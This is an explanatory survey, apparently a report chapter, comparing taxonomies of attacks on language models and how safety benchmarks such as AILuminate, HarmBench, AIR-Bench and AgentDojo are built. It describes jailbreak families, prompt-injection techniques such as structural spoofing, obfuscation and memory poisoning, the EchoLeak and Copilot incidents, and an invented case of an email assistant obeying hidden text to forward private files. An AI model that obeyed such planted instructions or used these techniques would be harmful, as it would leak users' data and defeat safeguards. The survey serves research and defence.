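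One attack taxonomy first separates black-box from white-box attacks. Black-box attackers may reword the prompt, search automatically for one that works, get another language model to write it, spread the attack over several messages, or exploit a known weakness in how models work. White-box attackers may change the model or use its internal signals to construct an input. Two companion taxonomies cover weaknesses and defences, so a reader can go from an attack to the weakness it exploits and then to possible defences.

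An attack method gets every label that applies to it. The persona that produced the bank letter would count as both hiding the attacker's intent behind a story and exploiting the model's susceptibility to role-play. If the fraudster had used another language model to write the persona, the attack would get a third label. MLCommons' jailbreak taxonomy would place the same prompt in one leaf category or leave it out.

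Hong and colleagues allowed multiple labels per attack because a single label hides combinations of categories. But the categories then overlap, so their totals add up to more than the number of attacks, and one very successful method can raise the average of several categories at once. Even without overlap, the average of a category with few methods depends heavily on each one. When Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks, leaving out one method could reverse which category looked stronger.

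A taxonomy coded by hand from papers leaves out attacks that those papers don't cover. Hong and colleagues drew on earlier surveys and bibliographies, so they could easily have missed attacks that those sources overlooked. They also classified published methods, and researchers publish methods that are new or unusually effective. Fraudsters have no reason to publish a simple tactic that works, such as making the same request five times.

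### Recording the attacks people make

Researchers can find such attacks by asking people to attack a model and keeping the transcripts. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, did this with 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model the university had developed for Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to make biased statements, give harmful information or reveal a secret word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and succeeded in 185 of them.

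The taxonomy comes only partly from these conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues took most of its content from earlier papers, reducing one list of forty persuasion techniques to six categories, for example. They then refined the scheme with what they saw in the challenge and used it to label the conversations by hand. It has seven families:

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
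| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or sets the request in a story | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model goals that compete with its safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Surrounds the request with complex or distracting material | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, emotion or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Introduces false premises or gradually more harmful content | 198 | 17.2% |
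| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |

The conversation counts in the table add up to far more than 1,364 because the students often combined techniques. "Data poisoning" here means manipulating the conversation, not the training data.

Transcripts contain information that papers on single methods usually lack, such as which techniques people try first and which ones they combine. They also include failed attempts and 110 conversations in which the students asked directly for what they wanted. Seven of those 110 direct requests worked, which provides a baseline for judging how much the techniques helped.

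The success rates are weak evidence about which family is most dangerous. Students chose their own techniques, and some tasks were much easier than others. On one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, the success rate was 48 per cent. A family that students used more often on that task would look more effective than it was. All the figures come from a single small model.

A challenge can only record attacks that its participants can make. The students had neither the time nor the computers to run a program like GCG, although they could try strings that other researchers had already found. Giarrusso and colleagues put attacks that relied mainly on these strings in a separate group outside the seven families. That group had the highest success rate, 12 out of 51. Because the students attacked the model directly through a chat, the challenge could not record indirect prompt injections.

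### Taking prompt injection apart

Most of these schemes cover planted instructions only briefly. Iyer and colleagues devote 47 of their 507 leaves to prompt injection, and NIST's index has a single entry for indirect prompt injection. Two groups of researchers have each built a taxonomy of prompt injection alone, and they divide it in almost completely different ways.

#### PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify how an attacker constructs the injected text. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. They began with a thought experiment. Suppose that an attacker wants an email assistant to send some meeting notes to an outside address. If this request stays the same, what else in the text can the attacker change to make the assistant comply? They identified six things, and each became a class:

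- The instruction itself, for example by telling the model to drop its earlier instructions (instruction manipulation).
- The apparent source, by imitating the formatting of a trusted message (structural spoofing).
- How easily a filter can read the text (obfuscation).
- The reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority (social engineering).
- The situation, by giving the model a role or a fictional setting (scenario framing).
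- The form of the response, for instance by forbidding a refusal (output coercion).

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis label the shortest piece of text that makes one of these changes, so one attack can belong to several classes. An attacker who claims in plain words to be the user's boss is using social engineering, but the same claim inside a fake system tag is structural spoofing.

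Damianakis and Psounis derived their classes by reasoning about how models handle instructions, and also compared them with recorded attacks. They merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 of them and support each label with a quotation. One author checked a sample of 300.

Instruction manipulation appeared in 99 per cent of the attacks from existing benchmarks. The definition almost guarantees this, since an injection has to give an instruction and even a plain command counts as instruction manipulation. The taxonomy therefore distinguishes attacks mainly through its other five classes.

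The other classes differed greatly between attacks written for benchmarks and attacks made by people facing a live defence. Obfuscation appeared in 5 per cent of the benchmark attacks but in 69 per cent of a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant. Some of the competition's defences were filters for suspicious text, so contestants had good reason to disguise theirs. This suggests that a taxonomy based only on benchmark datasets would underestimate obfuscation, though one competition can't show what attackers do in general.

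PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the wording. Leaving out how the text arrives is a serious omission for anyone investigating an incident. Damianakis and Psounis applied their classes to thirteen publicly disclosed attacks and found that the delivery was the important trick in many of them, such as hiding an instruction in an unseen part of a web page.

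#### The nine dimensions

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that receives it, because the same words can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. For example, a document might tell the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An assistant asked to summarise the document should not send the report, but one asked to follow the document's instructions should.

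Chang and colleagues describe each attack along nine dimensions with two values each:

| Dimension | First value | Second value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source label | The system treats the source as untrusted | The system treats the source as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text | Several pieces that work together |
| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden from the user |
| Interpretability | A person can read it directly | It needs decoding or translation |
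| Conditionality | No condition | Acts only if a condition is met |
| Agent state | No lasting change to the agent | Changes its memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of its actions or answers |
| User's task | Disrupts it | Leaves it intact |

The taxonomy includes a dimension only if it makes a distinction that the other dimensions can't fully express and changing its value affects defence, for example by changing what a defence has to observe. The agent-state dimension qualifies because some defences work by limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do. If an attacker gets a malicious rule into the agent's memory, the agent may later treat the rule as trusted, in which case these defences will no longer stop the attack.

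Security researchers demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by putting visible instructions in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary had helped. When the user answered, Copilot saved a malicious instruction that affected later conversations. Chang and colleagues classify this attack as conditional, agent-modifying and task-preserving. PIAtlas would record how the attacker worded the instruction, but it treats memory as a delivery route like any other.

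Conversely, PIAtlas lists a false claim of authority, an emotional appeal and a fictional setting as three different techniques, but none of the nine dimensions separates them. The nine dimensions would probably be more useful to a developer choosing between defences, and PIAtlas to a tester who needs a varied set of injected texts.

Nine two-way dimensions allow 512 combinations, and Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each. The examples show that the combinations are conceivable, but not that attackers use them. The six real attacks they analyse can't establish this either, because Chang and colleagues chose them for variety. Their approach also needs information that is often missing. For example, AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of prompt injection against agents, doesn't specify which sources the system trusts, so they had to leave that label unknown.

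Both taxonomies depend on their authors' understanding of models and defences, so they may miss attacks that work for reasons nobody has thought of yet. Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a "heuristic approximation" and would add a seventh only if, among other conditions, it appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents. Iyer and colleagues, by contrast, included lowest-level categories for attacks that none of their 932 papers mentioned. Chang and colleagues set no minimum number of sources. They suggest that agents that handle images and sound may need a dimension for the medium of the attack, and that multi-agent systems may need one for whether an injection spreads between agents.

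## How taxonomies are tested and compared

Computer security researchers had criteria for a good taxonomy long before there were attacks on chatbots. In 1994 Carl Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory published a taxonomy of security flaws in computer programs, with fifty real flaws as examples. They classified each flaw by how it got into the program, when it got in, and which part of the system it was in. They also warned that a taxonomy is not neutral, because its categories determine which facts people record. For example, few people will find out when a flaw entered a program unless they are asked to record it.

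John Howard and Thomas Longstaff set out a checklist in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the US. They wanted categories to be:

- mutually exclusive, so that an item in one category can't also belong to another
- exhaustive, so that every item has a category
- unambiguous, so that the definitions settle where an item goes
- repeatable, so that different people classify the same item in the same way
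- accepted, meaning logical enough for others to adopt
- useful, meaning that they give some insight into the field.

Howard and Longstaff expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of these properties. Some are also easy to achieve without making the taxonomy useful. A category called "other" makes any taxonomy exhaustive, and a taxonomy with a single category is exclusive and perfectly repeatable, but neither helps anyone choose a defence.

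In the method Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann describe in *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems* (2013), the designer first decides who will use the taxonomy and for what, then picks one overarching characteristic to which every category must relate. For PIAtlas, that characteristic would be how an attacker constructs the injected text. The designer then alternates between reasoning from concepts and sorting real examples until the taxonomy meets a list of conditions. MLCommons' group built its jailbreak tree in much the same way.

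One of Nickerson's conditions is that every category contains at least one real object. Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy would fail, since 106 of its 507 leaves contain no attack from their papers. Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions would pass, because the six real attacks they analysed include both values of every dimension. The condition makes sense for a description of known attacks, but less so for a defender's checklist, which should include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

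### One email in five schemes

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to summarise the day's email. A message from a stranger contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the files in a private folder to an outside address. The assistant forwards the files and then writes a good summary.

The case is invented, but EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also let an attacker steal data by email. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker's instructions were worded as if they were for the human recipient, which helped the instructions get past a filter.

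| Scheme | Where the invented email goes | What the placement leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | That the assistant had more access than it needed |
| MITRE ATLAS | A path from a concealed prompt, through indirect prompt injection, to data theft with the agent's tools | Whether the user still got the summary |
| OWASP top ten for 2025 | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency | The order of events |
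| Iyer and colleagues' grid | Indirect injection, in the row for either hijacking or information exfiltration | That the text was hidden |
| Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions | Untrusted source, one piece, hidden, readable, unconditional, no lasting change to the agent, unrelated topic, changed actions, user's task intact | What the attacker wanted |

The NIST placement identifies the damage and the route in a few words. But the entry has the same number under all three of its goals, so an analyst who receives only the number can't tell that the attacker stole anything.

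The ATLAS path shows that a filter might have found the white text or a rule might have blocked the transfer. MITRE's catalogue also includes a comparable case, in which researchers showed how to steal data from the Slack AI assistant through an indirect prompt injection. But the investigator first has to reconstruct the sequence of events, which takes more work than choosing a category.

Of the five schemes, only OWASP's has a category for the design fault. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send files to strangers, and removing that permission would have stopped the theft whatever the email contained. But OWASP uses the same prompt injection entry whether the instruction comes from the user or from a stranger's email.

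The email could fit two cells in Iyer and colleagues' grid. The assistant took an action, which suggests hijacking, but the attacker wanted information, which suggests exfiltration. Their rule about output and action separates hijacking from safety bypass, so it doesn't settle this. When they mapped existing benchmarks to the grid, they chose the row by the attacker's goal, which would put the email under exfiltration.

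The nine dimensions record that the user received a good summary and so had little reason to suspect anything. But all nine labels would be the same if the white text had told the assistant to delete the files. Losing the files and having a stranger read them are very different incidents for the company, and NIST's categories of attacker goals separate them.

Assigning the nine labels also requires more information than the email provides. The first label would change if the same text had come from a colleague's account and the company's system trusted internal mail.

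### One label or several

OWASP's three labels for the email break the first rule on Howard and Longstaff's list. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

Giving each attack a single label makes counting possible, because the categories' shares then add up to 100 per cent. Hong and colleagues cite a rival survey that files each jailbreak under its dominant mechanism, and MLCommons' tree uses a similar rule. But someone has to decide which mechanism dominates. The email attack needed a planted instruction, a way to hide it and an assistant with too much access, and the theft might have failed if any one of them had been missing.

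Hong and colleagues allow several labels per attack, as do Damianakis and Psounis. In Damianakis and Psounis's data, the average attack from existing benchmarks belonged to 1.9 of PIAtlas's six classes, and the average attack from the LLMail-Inject competition belonged to 3.3. Allowing only one label per attack would lose much of this information.

These averages slightly exaggerate the problem, because nearly every attack has the instruction manipulation class. About 23 per cent of the benchmark attacks and 77 per cent of the competition attacks had three or more classes, so they combined at least two besides instruction manipulation. A rule that excludes mixed attacks would therefore remove a much larger share of the attacks people tried against a live defence than of those benchmark designers wrote.

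Treating each combination as its own category would make the categories mutually exclusive again, but there would be too many of them. The 4,663 benchmark attacks have 41 combinations of classes. If the techniques within the classes count too, there are 631 combinations, with an average of about seven attacks in each.

Another solution is to make the categories exclusive at a different level. In PIAtlas, nearly every labelled piece of text belongs to one class, even when the whole attack belongs to several. Damianakis and Psounis compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table but a molecule can contain many elements. Nickerson's method instead allows several dimensions, and each classified item has exactly one value in each dimension. Chang and colleagues' taxonomy has this form.

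Recording several labels is usually safer. An analyst who needs a simple count can later use a published rule to reduce them to one, but can't recover labels that nobody recorded.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. A company might need one if it files its incidents under OWASP's entries and a client asks for a report in ATLAS's terms.

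Converting between taxonomies is often easy in only one direction. OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection lists three ATLAS techniques: direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks. Someone converting from ATLAS to OWASP can put all three under that entry, but someone converting the other way has to re-examine each incident to find out which technique the attacker used.

Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 other schemes, including the NIST taxonomy and the August 2026 editions of ATLAS and OWASP's list. Of the 1,488 categories in those 44 schemes, 779 correspond to at least one PIAtlas class. The other 709 describe something that PIAtlas leaves out, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model.

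Even the schemes that cover how attackers write their prompts divide the subject differently. One has 29 techniques and another has five. A third puts most handwritten attacks in a single category, "manual template", which could correspond to any of PIAtlas's classes. About three-quarters of the competition attacks used structural spoofing, in which the attacker imitates the formatting of a trusted message, but only 8 of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in most detail have a category for it. ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not.

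Iyer and colleagues found an even more lopsided match when they compared their grid with a survey of attacks on AI agents, which covers 128 papers and defines six attack routes. Everything in the survey's scope fell into just one of the grid's 24 cells, hijacking through indirect injection. A team that converted its records from the survey's scheme to the grid would lose nearly all the detail.

A crosswalk can also pair categories that have little in common. Iyer and colleagues match safety bypass to "tampering" in the older STRIDE checklist. Tampering normally means changing data without permission, but someone who persuades a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter hasn't changed any data.

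Damianakis and Psounis also use their crosswalk to test whether PIAtlas is exhaustive, and report that none of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class. This is only moderate evidence, because they both designed the six classes and decided what fitted them. They could also avoid adding a class for an awkward category by setting it aside as belonging to another dimension. A stronger test would have outsiders do the mapping.

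### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Repeatability is easier to measure. Two people classify the same attacks separately, and a researcher counts how often they agree.

The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when one category is much larger than the rest. In Iyer and colleagues' grid, about 74 per cent of the leaves are safety bypasses. Suppose two raters are asked whether each attack is a safety bypass, and each answers yes at random 74 per cent of the time without reading the attacks. They would both say yes 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.5476 of the time and both say no 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.0676 of the time, so they would agree on about 61.5 per cent of the attacks.

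Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 86 per cent of the attacks, kappa is (0.86 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615), or about 0.64. A kappa of 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Many researchers follow a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch in calling values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", though Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary.

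The same raw agreement is more impressive with many categories, because chance agreement is usually lower. Two experts who placed real attacks in the grid's 24 cells agreed on 86.1 per cent of them, almost the same as in the invented example. But their kappa was 0.84, which implies that they would have agreed on only about 13 per cent by chance.

### Checks on the 507 leaves

Iyer and colleagues first checked Gemini, the model that had placed most of the attacks in the taxonomy. Experts reviewed 200 of the attacks it had placed using their descriptions and judged 92.0 per cent of the placements correct. Of the 16 errors, 12 were in the right branch but on the wrong leaf. Accuracy was lowest for information disclosure, where 11 of 15 placements were correct.

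Two experts separately reviewed 115 attacks. Iyer and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, classify the original 200 attacks using the same instructions given to Gemini. The experts' figure for rows in the table below is calculated from the published counts of disagreements.

| Agreement on | Two experts, 115 attacks | Gemini and Claude, 200 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf (507 categories) | 70.4% (kappa 0.70) | 63.0% |
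| Cell (24 categories) | 86.1% (kappa 0.84) | 80.5% |
| Row (4 categories) | 93.9% | 94.5% |

Agreement rises down each column because two raters who choose the same leaf also choose the same cell and row. The figures support using the grid for broad claims, such as "most published attacks are safety bypasses", but give much less support to claims about how many attacks belong to a particular leaf.

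The experts disagreed especially often about information disclosure attacks, putting 6 of the 15 in different cells. One disputed attack extracted documents from the collection that an assistant searches and, like the invented email, could count as hijacking or as exfiltration. After discussing their disagreements, the experts agreed on the cell for 89.6 per cent of the attacks, but the figure from before the discussion is a better guide to how often two people working separately from the same instructions would agree.

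Even that figure may be too high, because both experts reviewed Gemini's answer instead of starting from a blank form. People who see the same suggestion are more likely to give the same answer.

One expert accepted 92 per cent of Gemini's placements and the other accepted 72 per cent. The second expert often rejected a placement in favour of a more specific leaf. The headline accuracy of 92.0 per cent matches the more lenient expert's rate, so a stricter standard would probably have produced a much lower figure.

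Iyer and colleagues chose not to publish a kappa for these verdicts, noting that kappa can be misleadingly low when most answers are the same. That is a real problem with kappa, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two experts. If one expert accepts 92 per cent of the placements and the other accepts 72 per cent of the same placements, they must disagree on at least 20 per cent of them.

### Checks on PIAtlas

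For PIAtlas, the first author labelled 300 attacks without seeing the labels that Claude Opus 5.5 had given them or which dataset they came from. Each attack required six yes-or-no decisions, one per class. The author and the model agreed on 97.7 per cent of these 1,800 decisions, with a kappa of 0.95.

Small error rates add up when an attack needs several labels. The author and the model agreed on all six decisions for 87.3 per cent of the attacks, but chose exactly the same techniques for only 56 per cent. Damianakis and Psounis therefore base their findings mainly on classes.

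Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be lower for one class than another even when raters agree more often on it. For instruction manipulation, the author and the model disagreed on one attack out of 300, which gives 99.7 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.92. For structural spoofing, they agreed on 98.7 per cent of attacks, but kappa was higher, at 0.97. Kappa was lower for instruction manipulation because about 98 per cent of the attacks had that class, so chance alone would have produced agreement on most of them.

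The model applied some labels to too many attacks. For example, it applied the social engineering label to 142 of the 300 attacks, while the author applied it to 131. Damianakis and Psounis used these differences to correct their estimates for the whole collection. The correction lowered the estimated share of LLMail-Inject attacks with obfuscation from 69 to 63 per cent, still far above the share in benchmarks.

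These figures show that Claude can apply the classes as their designer does. There was no second human rater, so we can't tell from them whether two other people would agree. Someone who has only the written definitions may find the boundaries harder to apply than the designer does.

Chang and colleagues tested automatic labelling on 1,049 cases. Four models matched the human labels perfectly on whether an attack came in several pieces and whether it needed decoding, because fixed rules decided those labels. It was harder to label whether an instruction was related to the user's task, because the answer depends on how broadly the rater defines the task. Chang and colleagues counted booking a flight and booking a hotel as different topics, but a travel company might reasonably count them as the same one.

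### Testing whether the categories are useful

People can agree perfectly about distinctions that don't matter, so high agreement doesn't make a taxonomy useful. Damianakis and Psounis looked for evidence that their classes reflect real similarities between attacks. They used a language model to convert each of the 4,663 benchmark attacks into a list of numbers. Software then sorted the lists into 33 groups without using the PIAtlas labels.

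Agreement between the groups and the labels was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.36 at first and rose to 0.51 when the model was told to represent the text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic. Grouping the attacks by benchmark alone scored 0.40.

The test gives little reason to think that the classes describe similarities that hold across benchmarks. Attacks from different benchmarks almost never ended up in the same group, even when they used exactly the same techniques. The software was therefore grouping attacks partly by each benchmark's writing style.

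Chang and colleagues tested usefulness more directly, by changing an attack's categories to see whether the results changed. They had a model rewrite 40 cases from the office-assistant part of AgentDojo so that the planted instruction applied only under a certain condition, was related to the user's task, and changed the content of the assistant's actions but not which actions it took. GPT-5.6-Luna, the model under test, had resisted all 40 original attacks, but 7 of the new versions succeeded.

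Testing only the original cases would have missed this weakness, which is a good reason to test other combinations of the nine dimensions. But Chang and colleagues changed three dimensions at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The new wording may also have helped the attacks, regardless of category. Rewriting the same 40 attacks without changing their categories would have shown how much of the difference came from the wording.

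## How the test cases of a safety benchmark are chosen and written

The designers of a safety benchmark first choose which hazards to cover and define what counts as a violation. They then write or collect test cases, add attacks, remove bad cases, decide which cases to publish and give the set a version number. The order varies, and some designers skip a step.

Four benchmarks illustrate the work:

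- AILuminate v1.0, by Ghosh and colleagues, tests general-purpose chatbots with written requests.
- *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares automated jailbreak methods and the models they are used against.
- *AIR-Bench 2024* tests whether chatbots refuse requests that regulations or company policies treat as risky.
- *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can do their work without obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in their data.

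### Choosing the hazards

MLCommons' working group chose AILuminate's twelve hazards by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers, and it held no public comment period. The group left out some hazards, such as social bias, that it couldn't test with a single request and reply. For example, a tester can tell whether a chatbot is biased toward recommending nursing to women only by comparing its answers to many women and men.

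Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, which list what customers may not do with a model. They used the summary as a guide to write test items in seven subject categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment.

*AIR-Bench 2024* takes its categories directly from eight government regulations in the EU, the US and China, and from 16 policies of nine companies. The risks were extracted by hand and arranged in a tree with four broad categories at the top and 314 narrow ones at the bottom. A company that has to comply with a rule can look up the matching category. One such category is automated decisions about credit, which HarmBench doesn't cover.

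But regulators and companies mostly write rules about risks they already know. Yu and colleagues point out that AIR-Bench doesn't specify what risks might emerge outside these institutions. A rule also reflects the interests of whoever wrote it. For example, one of AIR-Bench's categories is "disrupting social order", which a government could apply to a peaceful protest.

### Defining a violation

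AILuminate's assessment standard defines acceptable and unacceptable responses for each hazard. A chatbot may describe fraud and most other crimes but not help with them. The rule for child sexual exploitation also prohibits descriptions of abuse.

Some definitions leave gaps. One treats a false and damaging claim as unacceptable if it concerns a living person, and acceptable if it concerns a fictional character or someone who died at least 25 years ago. It doesn't cover people who died less than 25 years ago.

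Designers sometimes choose a rule because it is easy to apply. Under AILuminate's standard, medical, legal, financial or electoral advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, and annotators don't check whether the advice is correct. An annotator with no medical training can apply this rule consistently. But a response that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine would pass if it added "consult a doctor", even though the right dose without that warning would fail.

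Mazeika and colleagues count a response as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if it did it badly. For example, a model fails the test if it writes a broken program for recording someone's keystrokes. This separates the model's willingness to cause harm from its skill, which is useful for comparing safety training but less useful for estimating how much real damage the response could do.

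### Where the cases come from

MLCommons paid three companies to write AILuminate's prompts. It invited six of more than 25 candidates to submit full proposals, then chose the three after scoring the proposals and interviewing the companies. Each supplied about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over the hazards and two types of user. The "naive" user asks for something harmful in plain words. The "knowledgeable" user has a basic understanding of AI safety and adds a misleading context, for example by claiming to be a safety researcher.

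Suppliers had to provide new prompts, though they could write several variants of one original. They also had to tell MLCommons whether a language model had written or translated any part of a prompt.

GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did most of the drafting for AIR-Bench, writing prompts for each of its 314 categories. Human experts revised each prompt, usually two or three times, and fed the improved versions back to the models as examples. One draft only asked the model being tested to decide whether a client could have a loan. The revised version told the model that it was working for a bank and gave the client's name, income, credit score and existing debts.

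Who writes the test cases affects which ones a benchmark contains. Experts know which details make a request dangerous or realistic, but they are few and expensive. MLCommons' main suppliers could use machine translation for Hindi prompts and had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. MLCommons therefore had Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, work with psychologists, social workers and journalists on another 2,000 prompts about hate and sex-related crimes.

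Crowd workers and other non-specialists can produce far more cases than specialists, but they tend to use tricks they already know. In Giarrusso and colleagues' challenge in Rome, for example, students put the model in a role or a story in about half of their conversations. Writers may also favour their own vocabulary and interests, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a way a benchmark can fail. MLCommons reduced this problem by hiring several suppliers, but it did not record the writers' demographics or seek out people from underrepresented groups.

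Logs of real conversations show what people ask chatbots. But they come from the users of a particular product, and the most serious requests may be too rare to fill a category. Privacy is another obstacle, and Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use real users' prompts for these hazards. They did compare the lengths of AILuminate's prompts with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out chatbots. That comparison can reveal unusually long or short prompts, but not whether a real fraudster would ask for the same things.

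Model-generated prompts are cheap, so a benchmark can cover hundreds of categories. But a model trained to be safe may write mild or obvious versions of harmful requests, and it might recognise its own style when it is later tested on them. In AIR-Bench's original results, two models from Anthropic's Claude 3 series had the highest refusal rates, and a third model from that series had helped write the prompts. This may have given the two models an advantage, or they may simply have been more cautious. Comparing results on human-written and model-written prompts, one of the remedies Ghosh and colleagues list for this problem, could help show which explanation is right.

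### When the test case is an environment

Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments for AgentDojo: an office workspace (with email, a calendar and files), a Slack messaging system, a travel agency and a bank. They filled these with invented data, which they wrote by hand or generated with language models and then checked. The agent can read and change the data with 74 tools, for instance by sending an email or paying a bill.

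Each security case combines a user's task with an attacker's task. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. Debenedetti and colleagues left placeholders in the data where an outsider could plausibly add text. They also recorded which tools an agent needs for each user task, so they could put the attacker's instructions where the agent would read them.

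Within each environment, they paired every user task with every attacker's task:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Security cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The pairing produces many cases from a modest amount of writing, but many of them repeat the same attacker's task. The 240 workspace cases contain only six such tasks, so an agent vulnerable to one of them could fail as many as 40 cases.

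After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. In the bill example, the programs would look at the payments the agent made. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted instructions might take it over too.

AgentDojo measures usefulness as well as security because an agent that never opens a file is safe from malicious instructions in files. It reports how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker succeeds. A defence that blocks every attack but also stops the agent paying bills would do well only on the last measure.

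An attack can also fail because the agent isn't capable of carrying it out. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often couldn't complete the attacker's task even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo users can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent still can't do the task, its failure to do it under attack is not evidence of security.

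### Adding attacks

The simplest way to add an attack is to rewrite each prompt. AIR-Bench used GPT-4o to write two variants of each base prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appeals to an authority, and human experts revised them. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, so if every base prompt has both variants, there are only 1,898 different requests, or about six per category.

Ghosh and colleagues warn against "bulking", in which a designer multiplies prompts by combining each one with many tactics or changing it slightly. The extra prompts are useful for comparing tactics, but they don't cover any new hazards. Designers can avoid misleading readers by stating how many original prompts there were.

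MLCommons keeps its jailbreak tests separate from AILuminate's ordinary safety test, which lets it calculate the resilience gap. According to MLCommons, version 0.5 of the jailbreak tests used 1,200 text prompts across the same twelve hazards as the ordinary test, with attacks that included role-play, misdirection, encoding and changes of language.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful goals, which Mazeika and colleagues call "behaviours". An attack method turns each goal into prompts. Two hundred of the goals are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a written context (such as a profile of the intended victim), and 110 come with an image. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models against 18 attack methods, which ranged from sending the request unchanged to adding strings of gibberish generated by GCG. No method worked well on every model, but every model was vulnerable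 to at least one.

Attacks that adjust to the model are a harder test than fixed prompts, but they take more computing time. GCG needed about 20 minutes on a specialised chip to produce a single prompt for a small model. But Debenedetti and colleagues argue that a defence against any one known attack is extremely easy to build, so they designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add their own attacks and defences. PRISM Eval, a company that worked with MLCommons, found in a preliminary study that fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement could raise a prompt's success rate from 8 to 78 per cent.

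The people who design the attacks also matter. For a leaderboard it launched in July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models, looking for "universal jailbreaks", which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

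On xAI's Grok 4.5, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks, and the expert-guided search found 385 in half as many attempts. A benchmark that used only random combinations would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable Grok was. Neither search found any universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though attacks that worked on fewer requests wouldn't have counted.

### Removing bad cases

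A request that looks harmful can be a bad test case if many people have good reasons to make it. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of asking how to insert DNA into a virus. Biology students and researchers probably ask this far more often than attackers do, and a developer might reasonably want the model to answer. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed their candidate test cases several times to remove or change requests of this kind.

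The HarmBench team also wanted a large share of the requests to be ones where a model would help an attacker more than a search engine could. One author searched Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of three datasets. The author found answers to 55 per cent of the requests from MaliciousInstruct and 50 per cent of those from AdvBench, two earlier datasets, but to none of HarmBench's requests that come with a written context. This was a small test by someone with an interest in the result, but the difference is large and makes sense, because a search engine can't find a ready-made letter to a particular victim.

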